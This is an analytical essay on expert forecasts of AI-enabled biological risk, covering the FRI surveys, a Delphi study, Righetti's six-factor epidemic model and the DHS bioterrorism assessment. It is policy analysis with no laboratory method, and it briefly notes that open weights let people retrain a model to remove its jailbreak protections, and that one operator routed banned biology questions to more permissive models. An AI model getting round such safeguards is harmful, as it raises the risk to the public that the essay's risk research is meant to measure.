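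Together, these four tests probably favour the experts by a factor closer to the two to four that each gives alone than to the factor of about 65 that four independent tests would give, because they all reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts.

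Specialists in AI and climate both expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Biorisk experts may well also expect faster change than superforecasters do with engineered pathogens, but we can't tell from the tournament whether they are right.

So far, participants' short-run accuracy gives no clear reason to prefer either the 1% or the 0.01% estimate of extinction risk from engineered pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy was scored on only 38 questions, so luck had a large influence on the scores and could hide a modest link.

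More of the tournament's forecasts can be checked in 2030. Both groups predicted about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by then. The outcome will test how well they judge ordinary outbreaks, but it will be little test of how well they judge engineered ones unless one happens by then.

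## Expert estimates of how language models change the annual risk

The tournament's questions about pathogens didn't mention AI, so its answers can't show how much language models add to the risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put that question to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters in a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. News reports have treated the difference as AI's effect on the risk, but the survey doesn't support a claim that strong.

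### Who answered, and what they said

The participants answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a research consortium for engineering biology, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 78% had a doctorate and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The panel was larger and more senior than the tournament's group of 14 biorisk experts. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity are probably more worried about AI-enabled biological risk than most biologists, though the laboratory faculty may offset this a little.

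Each participant estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then considered thirteen scenarios in which language models had shown a particular ability in the first quarter of 2026. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and in another, models did well on long written questions about biological threats. The institute also asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to produce a living influenza virus.

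The VCT scenario raised the median expert's estimate to 1.5%, and some of the other scenarios raised it by about as much. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar. This near-agreement on an epidemic with 100,000 deaths fits the pattern of the 2022 tournament, where the two groups' estimates for engineered pathogens differed most on extinction and least on the mildest outcome.

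Individual experts may have disagreed even though the two medians agreed. In a sample of 46, the 95% confidence interval around a median runs roughly from the 16th-lowest answer to the 16th-highest, which leaves about 30 answers outside it. If the 2025 experts differed as much as the respondents in the later survey by Parry and colleagues, two of them would typically have disagreed by far more than the fivefold change that the VCT scenario produced.

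The choice of panel can matter as much as the assumption about AI. The tournament's experts estimated an annual risk of about 0.15% before 2030 that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. The 2025 experts estimated an annual risk of 0.3% that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000. If both estimates were right, about half of human-caused epidemics that killed more than 100,000 people would kill at least 80 million. That is hard to believe, so the 2025 panel was probably less pessimistic than the tournament's, even though it answered after two more years of progress in AI.

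The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5% if a model matched top virologists on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The difference between the medians is probably noise in a sample this small, but the second figure should have been clearly higher, because success in a laboratory is much more direct evidence of danger than a test score. One explanation is that many experts had a general answer for "AI turns out to be more capable than I expected" and gave something close to it each time. If so, the 1.5% contains little information about the written test in particular.

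### Reading "fivefold"

The usual summary of the survey, that AI with this ability would make an epidemic five times as likely, understates the ratio implied by the experts' forecasts. It compares 1.5% with their overall forecast of 0.3%, which already allows for some chance that AI gains the ability, so the forecast for a world where AI lacks it must be lower than 0.3%. If a forecaster gave AI a 5% chance of gaining the ability, that forecast would be 0.24% and the ratio between the two worlds about six. With a 10% chance, it would be 0.17% and the ratio nine. Most experts expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so they presumably gave a low chance to early 2026, and the ratio was probably not much above five.

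Even the corrected ratio isn't the effect of the ability, because worlds in which AI passes a hard test early differ in other ways too. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. In 20 of them AI progress is fast, which also means better design tools and more capable AI agents, and in the other 80 it is slow. The forecaster thinks that the ability the test measures raises the risk by half in any future, and gives these estimates:

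| Futures out of 100 | AI progress | Model passes the test by early 2026 | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast | Yes | 1.2% |
| 5 | Fast | No | 0.8% |
| 5 | Slow | Yes | 0.15% |
| 75 | Slow | No | 0.1% |

The average risk is 0.3% over all 100 futures, the same as the median expert's forecast, and 0.94% over the 20 futures in which a model passes. A survey would show this as a threefold rise, and the risk is more than six times as high in futures with a pass as in those without one. But the ability itself raises the risk by only half. The rest of the difference arises because a pass is much more common when progress is fast. The forecaster has made no mistake, because the question was about the risk in futures where a model passes, and most of those futures are dangerous for other reasons.

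The 1.5% estimate can also understate the risk from the ability itself. The condition concerned early 2026 and the epidemic 2028, so the experts had to allow about two years for attackers to learn what the models could do and for companies and governments to respond. If passing the test prompts stricter safeguards, the risk in futures where a model passes is lower than it would be with no response. The 1.5% averages over all these responses, so it is a poor estimate of the risk if nobody acted.

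The survey's outcome also covers any human cause, including accidents, and a chatbot that helps novices probably has little effect on leaks from professional laboratories. If such accidents made up a third of the 0.3% and AI left them unchanged, the risk from deliberate attacks would rise from 0.2% to 1.4%, a sevenfold increase. For someone who thinks that accidents make up most of the baseline, the implied proportional rise in attack risk is much larger than the overall increase in the survey.

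A health ministry planning for 2028 can use the conditional forecast, because it needs to know how high the risk is once a model has passed, whatever the cause. A government deciding whether to restrict the models needs the causal effect, because a restriction would remove the ability but not the other rapid changes happening alongside it. A survey could get closer to the causal effect by asking for the risk with and without the ability, assuming the same general pace of AI progress in both cases.

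The distinction began to matter within months, when the institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists. Perrigo (2025) reported in his TIME column, *In the Loop*, that human-caused pandemics could be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". But both figures in that comparison were forecasts for 2028, and neither was an estimate of the risk a year earlier. They also covered epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, which need not be pandemics.

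Experts who learned of the result should raise their forecasts for 2028 to 1.5% if all they learned from it was that the condition had been met. But they may also have learned that the test was easier for a machine, or less closely connected to real attacks, than they had assumed. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people later in 2025, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, on a slightly broader definition. The respondents were a different mix, and some may not have heard about o3, but the survey is evidence against treating 1.5% as what specialists came to believe after a model passed the test.

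### What the safeguards would do

In the survey, experts estimated how much a set of safeguards would reduce the annual risk if AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to produce influenza virus. In the 50% scenario, the median estimate was 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them. This reduction is about two-thirds of the total risk and almost nine-tenths of the increase above the 0.3% baseline. In the 10% scenario, the safeguards also brought the estimated risk close to the baseline.

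The 0.4% estimate assumes that two sets of safeguards are both in place. First, AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private, so users could reach the models only through the company's service. They would also protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Second, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check both who their customers are and what they order.

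The institute's key findings mention the jailbreak protections and the screening, but the private weights appear only in its fuller description. The paper's abstract refers to "LLM safeguards". A reader of the key findings could think that a company's safeguards and a screening law would nearly cancel the added risk, but the experts also assumed that no frontier model had open weights. Anyone who can download a model's weights can retrain it to remove the protections. Keeping all frontier weights private is probably the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because it needs the agreement of every government with a company able to build such a model.

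Because the measures are bundled, the 0.4% figure also doesn't separate their effects. Some of them partly substitute for each other. If screening stops nearly all dangerous orders, jailbreak protections add little, and if the models never help, fewer novices get as far as placing an order. The measures' individual benefits could therefore add up to more than their combined benefit. A government that adopted only the screening law couldn't tell from the combined figure how much that law would reduce the risk.

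The 0.3% baseline is an imperfect comparison because screening would also obstruct attackers who don't use AI. With screening and no dangerous AI, the risk might be lower. If it were 0.2%, AI would still double it to 0.4% even with the safeguards, although the published figures make it look as if the safeguards remove almost all of the increase.

These forecasts are conditional too. If the major economies all required screening and private weights, governments would probably be cooperating well and taking biological threats seriously, which would itself lower the risk. But governments might adopt such measures only after a frightening near miss, which would be a sign of higher risk. The experts may have set these possibilities aside and imagined only that the measures were in place. Any estimate of the measures' monetary value has to assume that they did.

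### Other surveys

Few surveys ask specifically about AI and epidemics, and those that do are not fully independent. Righetti, whose own model gives a baseline of 0.15% a year, is an author of the 2025 paper and thanks the institute for helping to run a forecasting survey for the model. Parry and colleagues, who also work with the institute, asked respondents to imagine a trial in which half of the novices using AI succeeded at three basic laboratory tasks. The median risk estimate was 1.3%, almost the same as the earlier panel's 1.25%. The tasks were easier than producing influenza virus, so the similar estimates could again mean that forecasters give a similar answer to any alarming result.

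*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger and broader survey by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Their three-round Delphi study, which ran from September to November 2025, asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. For each one, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

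On average, the specialists gave the category that includes biological weapons, "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", a 21% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). They gave it a 12% chance if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. If the risk is constant over the five years, the two figures equal about 4.6% and 2.5% a year, or 15 and 8 times the 2025 experts' baseline.

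Nearly all of that difference could be due to what the category includes. It covers biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, powerful explosives, autonomous weapons and malware. Outcomes that count as catastrophic include more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, a collapse of infrastructure across several countries and a global loss of privacy. Of the five written explanations published for this category, four discuss only cyberattacks and fraud, and the fifth mentions biology in passing. One expert wrote that cyberattacks already cause catastrophic damage every year, but gave the threshold as $20 billion instead of $100 billion. If others reasoned in the same way, the 21% is largely a forecast about cybercrime.

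The 2025 experts' baseline of 0.3% a year is about 1.5% over five years, which would be consistent with the 21% if biology accounted for one-fourteenth of the category. Their 1.5% a year is about 7% over five years, which would be consistent if biology accounted for a third. Saeri and colleagues' survey is therefore compatible with either estimate.

The way the survey collected its answers probably also raised the estimates. An even spread of the 100 points over the five levels would give catastrophe 20%. The specialists didn't spread them evenly, since their average severity was well above the middle of the scale. But whole points out of 100 make it awkward to express a chance of one in a thousand. All 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and models that work less well for some groups, received at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigation. It is hard to see how most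 of these risks could kill a million people by 2030. The published figures are also means, while the 2025 survey reported medians.

Only 84 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in this category, and participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. They were specialists in AI risk, not necessarily in biology, and Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts. Their results agree with forecasts on a Metaculus question to within a factor of ten, but that question is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, a far lower death threshold.

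Press coverage made these results sound more biological than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". It left out the financial route to catastrophe, which seems to have been the main one the experts had in mind. It also merged two categories with nearly the same score, one of which was AI systems "possessing dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon could belong to both categories, so adding their scores would count some disasters twice.

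The 2025 survey asked experts about named safeguards, while the 2026 survey deliberately gave only a short description of "pragmatic" steps. Saeri and colleagues accept that participants may have imagined different policies. The drop from 21% to 12% therefore shows that the specialists think safeguards can reduce the risk, but it can't be attributed to any particular policy.

This kind of survey suits cyberattacks better than biological attacks, because experts on cyberattacks can check their judgement against decades of recorded incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a biosecurity panel has no comparable database and has to reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper recommends adding people who know biological weapons programmes or work in biodefence, and training panellists to give calibrated estimates.

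Few people know both biological weapons and AI, and conditional questions partly get round this shortage. The 2025 experts knew biology, but most of them were wrong by years about when models would match top virologists. That mistake affects their 0.3% estimate but not their 1.5% estimate, which assumes that a model has already done so. Someone who trusts these experts more on biology than on AI could use their conditional estimates and get the probability of each condition from AI specialists, or from the test result itself if a model has already passed.

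## A model that multiplies six factors to estimate epidemic risk

The 2025 survey's 1.5% a year is a direct judgement of the whole risk, whereas Righetti's GovAI report multiplies estimates of six factors. He built the model to answer a question that AI companies' tests leave open, which is how much more likely an epidemic is if a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus. For attacks by individuals or groups of up to five, he concludes that AI with this ability, plus some skill at planning attacks, would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

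Laboratory skill explains only part of the increase. By a rough calculation from his central values, nearly half of it would disappear without his assumption that AI also makes most people twice as likely to try.

### The six factors

The model is

people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of escalation × deaths.

Righetti applies the model separately to people with doctorates in laboratory biology, to science graduates (people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) and to other adults, then adds the results. The table gives the values from his detailed estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

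| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
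| Chance of escalation | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths if it escalates | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

Of the six factors, the number of people has the best evidence. He starts from American statistics on degrees, reduces the count for older graduates whose skills may be out of date, leaves out people who couldn't afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to 4 to cover the rest of the world.

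Laboratory success is the chance that someone who tries to make a known virus succeeds, given suitable equipment and no police interference. The specialists he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own field, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. The survey by Williams and colleagues implied a chance of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. In an earlier assessment by Rose and colleagues, which he also used, 12 experts estimated 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. He checked these estimates against error rates in other skilled work. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and an expert fails at each one 3% of the time, roughly the error rate in surgery, the chance of completing them all is 0.97^14, or 65%. He gives these loose comparisons little weight.

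Operational success is the chance that someone who could do the laboratory work would also overcome practical obstacles outside it, such as detection. Success rates in past plots vary widely. In START's database, terrorists obtained a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in 263 of 581 attempts (45%), but individuals seeking biological agents did so in 10 of 48 (21%). Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target (6%), while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded (78%). Righetti estimates a rate of about 20% for novices in general, then raises it because someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more capable and determined than the average novice.

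The chance of escalation is the probability that a release kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable known pathogen exists, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which he rounds to 20%. The survey respondents split into two camps on whether such a pathogen exists, so he relied mostly on private conversations with experts, the details of which he withheld as too sensitive. Withholding them is reasonable, but it makes this the hardest factor for an outsider to check.

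He estimated the death toll from records of natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so the average depends heavily on how likely the worst epidemics are.

The remaining factor is the attempt rate, the chance that a person spends at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. It has the weakest evidence and matters most to the result.

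### Working the multiplication

The report's summary table gives slightly higher values for the two less trained groups: 33% for operational success, and 0.1% for the laboratory success of other adults. The baseline for PhDs is 150,000 × 20% × 67%, or about 20,000 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, they would carry out 0.006 attacks a year, a 0.6% annual chance of an attack. The same steps for the other groups, using the summary table's values, give this table.

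| Group | Capable people, baseline | Annual chance of attack, baseline | Capable people, with AI | Annual chance of attack, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,000 | 0.60% | 40,000 | 1.2% |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 0.20% | 726,000 | 4.4% |
| Other adults | 66,000 | 0.07% | 660,000 | 1.3% |
| Total | 152,000 | 0.87% | 1.4 million | 6.9% |

With a 20% chance of escalation, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.17% at baseline and 1.4% with AI. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 4,300 and 34,000 expected deaths a year. The probabilities are close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%, but the expected deaths are more than double the published 2,000 and 14,000.

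In the AI scenario, laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% for PhDs, from 1% to 11% for science graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% for other adults. The attempt rate also doubles for everyone except PhDs, because Righetti thinks more people would try if they knew they were more likely to succeed. This is plausible, but he offers no data on the size of the effect. Without the doubling, the scenario's total falls from 1.4% to 0.8%.

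The operational factor doesn't change, even though the scenario includes an AI system that helps with planning. He assumes that this help is exactly offset because the people AI newly makes capable in the laboratory would be less able than those who could have managed alone. The model therefore can't show how much the planning help adds by itself.

The report also labels this factor inconsistently. One detailed table calls it a success rate, while the summary and results tables call it the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". The calculation treats it as a success rate, because the number of capable PhDs falls from 33,000 to 22,000 at this step, as it would if 67% succeeded. If 67% failed, 11,000 would remain. At baseline, both readings give a total of about 0.17% a year. In the AI scenario, treating the factor as a failure rate would give 2.4% instead of 1.4%.

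The factor's value for the less trained groups also differs, at 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. The 26% is the geometric midpoint of the 10–70% range, and 33% is close to the average of a skewed distribution with that range. These two figures probably describe the same distribution, but 50% matches neither its midpoint nor its average. Using 26% instead of 33% lowers the baseline only from 0.17% to 0.16%.

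### What the simulation does

Righetti calculated his published results by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor, with values near the middle of its range more likely, and multiplies them. It repeats this 100,000 times. The published result is the median of these answers, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. Unlike the result of a single multiplication, the interval reflects uncertainty about all the factors at once.

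The simulated medians differ from the products above mainly because some of the published central values are averages and others are medians. For deaths, he assumes a lognormal distribution with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Its median is 1 million, the geometric midpoint of the range, but a few enormous epidemics pull its average up to about 2.7 million, close to his central value of 2.5 million. Multiplying the 0.15% annual chance by the median gives 1,500 deaths a year, which is nearer the simulated median of 2,000 than the 3,750 that 2.5 million gives.

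The medians for each group also don't add up to the median for all groups together. The median annual chance of an attack is 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for other adults, which adds up to 0.5%, but the simulated median for all three groups together is about 1%. This is because at least one group gets an unusually high value in most simulation rounds, and high values lie much further from the median than low ones.

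As with the baseline, the average number of deaths in the AI scenario is well above the median of 14,000 a year. It is about 58,000 a year if the simulated deaths follow a lognormal distribution.

### How often people would try

Within each group, the top of the range for the attempt rate is about 100 times the bottom. If the factors are independent and lognormal, the variances of their logarithms add, so we can calculate each factor's share of the uncertainty. The attempt rate accounts for about 60% of the variance in the chance of an epidemic started by a PhD, and about half for one started by a science graduate. For science graduates, laboratory success accounts for another third.

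Righetti looked for evidence in several places, which disagree widely. The figures below are for science graduates or the general public.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024, about half of them graduates | 0.01 |
| Case review: about 2.5 groups or people since 1970 who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could | 0.002 |
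| 32 plots against American presidents | 0.1 in the main text, 0.0025 in the appendix |
| Share of people with extreme beliefs who act on them | 0.0005 |
| Survey by Williams and colleagues, for non-experts | 0.1 |
| Value in the model, science graduates | 0.03 |

The main text and the appendix give different rates for presidential plots, and the appendix appears to be right. About 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years is roughly 14 billion person-years, so 32 plots is about one per 400 million person-years. The main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million, which is about 30 times too high. This matters because he says attempts at epidemic terrorism may be about as common as these plots. With the corrected figure, the model's 0.03 is higher than every estimate in the table except the survey's, which he considers an upper bound.

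The appendix also ends with an overall estimate of one attempt per billion people a year (0.001 per million), much lower than the rate the model uses. This passage may be left over from an earlier draft, since it mentions survey responses that he was still collecting. If the attempt rate were 30 times lower in every group, the baseline would fall from 0.15% a year to 0.005%.

If the model's attempt rates apply to everyone in each group, about 2.6 people a year worldwide spend at least a month on such a project, two of them without a science degree. That would be more than 80 attempts from 1993 to 2024, compared with 13 recorded cases of people pursuing any biological agent other than a toxin. Righetti argues that the records miss many attempts. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people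 a year actually intended to use it. A similar undercount could explain the gap between the model and the record, but nobody outside law enforcement can check whether one exists.

An error that affects all groups equally wouldn't change the sevenfold rise, because it would cancel out when the AI scenario is divided by the baseline. The rise does depend on how much more often PhDs try than other people. Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, since they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. The FBI's main suspect in the anthrax letters was such an expert. At baseline, PhDs account for about 70% of the risk in the table of capable people. With AI, science graduates account for 63%, because there are over 100 times as many of them. AI would raise the risk about 18-fold if PhDs were no more likely to try than science graduates, and less than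 threefold if they were 100 times as likely.

AI might change both the laboratory success rate and the attempt rate of science graduates, and the two effects reinforce each other. In the model, raising only their laboratory success to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their attempt rate to one per million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year. A company that measures only whether its AI model teaches laboratory skills would miss this interaction.

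### How long people keep trying

Most people who started such a project would give up. Righetti assumes that the number still trying halves each time the length of the effort doubles. Of those who kept going for a month, about 32% would still be trying after three months, 16% after six months and 8% after a year. He based this on past terrorist plots and the 2025 survey, and compared it with how quickly people abandon diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions.

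The survey's median respondent put a science graduate's chance of laboratory success at 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these with the share of people who last that long roughly reproduces the 1% in the model:

| How long they last | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
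| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| Total | | | 0.97% |

More than 80% of the successes come from the 16% who persist for at least six months. An AI system that helped only these people would leave out most of those who start.

Speeding up the work wouldn't be enough to raise the overall success rate to the AI scenario's 11%. If AI halved the time the work takes, twice as many people would last long enough to reach any given stage, so the success rate would roughly double to 2%. Even if everyone who started made a year's worth of progress before quitting, only about 7% would succeed, according to the survey's median. To reach 11%, AI would also have to help people past obstacles that currently stop those who keep trying for a year.

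The model seems to overstate the risk implied by its threshold, a trial in which AI raises science graduates' success rate by 10 percentage points over three months. It adds all 10 points to their overall success rate, but it also assumes that only 32% of real attackers would last three months. If the gain applied only to those attackers, the overall rate would rise by about three points, to 4%, and the annual chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario would be about two-fifths lower than the model estimates. The overstatement would be smaller if volunteers also dropped out of the trial, or if AI encouraged attackers to keep going.

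When Righetti wrote his report, he knew of no public study of how well non-experts do at this kind of laboratory work. Researchers have since run a randomised trial of novices using mid-2025 AI models, which provides the kind of direct evidence the laboratory factor lacked. The group without AI matters as much as the group with it, because its success rate affects the baseline risk. If 5% of unaided science graduates could succeed, instead of 1%, the six-factor model's baseline risk would nearly double.

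A trial also has to be large enough to detect the effect. With 75 people in each group, researchers using the model's values would expect about one success without AI and eight with it, a difference they would probably notice. If AI actually raised the success rate by only three percentage points, they would expect about three successes with it, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the reviewers thought

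In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Righetti picked the experts from his contacts, but looked for people whose published work took different views. They included Gary Ackerman, who studies unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, a book on bioweapons assessments. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its survey. Righetti advised the reviewers to spend about five hours and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

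The reviewers read a draft with his reasoning, gave a range for each factor and saw the estimate the model calculated from their answers. They could give a different final estimate if they thought the model was wrong. He then showed them a summary of the group's answers and let them revise their own.

| | Righetti, baseline | Reviewers, baseline | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
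| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had seen his numbers before giving their own. For some factors, some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. The six experts' median for the annual chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The two medians probably came from different people, since anyone who gave both estimates would have to believe that AI makes epidemics more common but much milder.

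The experts' median estimate was that AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with 89,000 to 981,000 in his model. For AI that also discovers new viruses, they expected 68,000 deaths a year, compared with his 52,000. In his model, nearly all of the extra harm in that scenario comes from deadlier epidemics, since the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%.

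GovAI's online summary of Righetti's report gives different headline figures: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths. These probabilities match the reviewers' medians, though the summary presents them as Righetti's conclusion. Citations of the report may therefore differ depending on which version they use.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers only individuals and small groups because Righetti wanted to know where AI would make the most difference. He cites several assessments that states, and probably some well-funded groups, can already make dangerous pathogens, so AI may add less to their ability. But states and large groups have far more money and staff than the attackers in the model, and they could do more harm with the same improvement in ability.

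The model excludes non-transmissible agents because their expected death toll seems low. Causing 1,000 deaths a year would take ten attacks that each killed 100 people, and biological terrorism killed nine people in total from 1970 to 2019. He makes an exception for the large-scale use of one such agent, which he thinks only better-funded groups could manage.

Some omissions could make his estimates too high. The AI scenario assumes that companies and governments add no new safeguards, because he wanted to measure the value of safeguards. The model also gives every attacker the same chance of starting an epidemic, but the reviewers thought this chance would vary with training. If untrained people choose or release pathogens less effectively, the model overstates the risk from science graduates and other adults, who account for more than 80% of the total in the AI scenario.

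Other omissions could make the estimates too low. The simulation treats attempts as independent, but attacks can inspire copycats. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and half of these were by people with no direct links to a group. A similar wave of epidemic terrorism could push the attempt rate far above its long-run average just as AI was making success more likely. The evidence for this is mixed, since COVID-19 doesn't seem to have increased interest in biological weapons within Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

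## Other risk models, and objections to multiplying probabilities

Righetti's model takes attackers' choices as given and assumes no new safeguards. Fixed choices had already caused problems in a much larger US government model. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which a presidential directive had ordered to guide biodefence spending. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, unanimously judged it unsuitable for managing risk.

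### What Homeland Security calculated

The assessment used an event tree, a method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. The tree starts with terrorists deciding how often to attack, then branches at each later step, such as their choice of target or whether the authorities intervene. Each branch has a probability, which can depend on earlier branches. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along it gives the scenario's probability. DHS multiplied this by the scenario's expected deaths and added up the results for all scenarios.

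*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a National Academies report, describes a DHS assessment with 17 stages and 28 biological agents. The tree for one agent could in theory have 350 million paths, although the largest tree that DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios. Each agent needed at least 5,448 probabilities, which DHS based on the judgement of dozens of weapons experts.

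The main result was a ranking of the agents by expected deaths. DHS divided every result by a constant so that the agents' averages added up to 1, and left the constant out of its report. Readers could learn that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether it was expected to kill ten people a year or ten thousand. The committee wrote that this step damaged the results "irreparably" for decision-making.

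### An attacker who responds to defences

The committee's most important objection was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes or equipment failures. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by five committee members, argues that terrorists instead choose the option that best serves their aims.

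A made-up example with two agents shows why this matters.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker picks it | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 10% | 5% |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths per attempt with this agent | 200 | 250 |
| Contribution to total risk | 120 | 100 |

An event tree ranks A as the greater risk. If the government buys a vaccine that cuts A's death toll by 80%, the tree's total falls from 220 expected deaths per attempt to 124. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would always pick B, so the true figure is 250 with or without the vaccine, and the government gains nothing by following the ranking.

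Fixed probabilities are less of a problem for describing the present, since the experts can account for attackers' current preferences. They fail when someone uses the risk model to compare defences, which was the purpose of the assessment. The same problem affects estimates of AI safeguards. The platform operator in Anthropic's first case sent biology questions to more permissive AI models after a ban, so a risk model that held users' choices fixed would have overstated the ban's benefit.

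Parnell and colleagues also argue that multiplying many small probabilities makes a serious threat look negligible. They say the method would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001, because experts would have given a small probability to that target and that weapon. This objection is weaker, because the tree adds its scenarios together. If terrorists are certain to attack one of 100 equally likely targets, each target has a 1% chance of being attacked, but those chances add up to 100%. Small products would mislead only an official who looked at them one at a time.

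The committee proposed three replacements, including a model from game theory and one in which the government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and responds, and the government then reacts to the attack. All three calculate the attacker's choice instead of taking it as an input, but they still need assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological programme suggests that real attackers can choose badly, so a model with a perfectly informed attacker probably overstates the danger. Running both kinds of model would give a range.

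DHS responded that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left it to decide which ones qualified. It updated the assessment in 2008, but Parnell and colleagues thought none of the changes would alter the committee's conclusions.

### Later models

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a much simpler exercise by Rose and colleagues, in which experts scored how AI would affect stages of biological misuse. Righetti used this assessment for laboratory success. Its range for novices, 0–5%, shows that such judgements do little to narrow the product of the probabilities. The top of the range is 50 times the 0.1% in Righetti's summary table for adults without a science degree, and multiplying by the bottom makes the whole risk zero.

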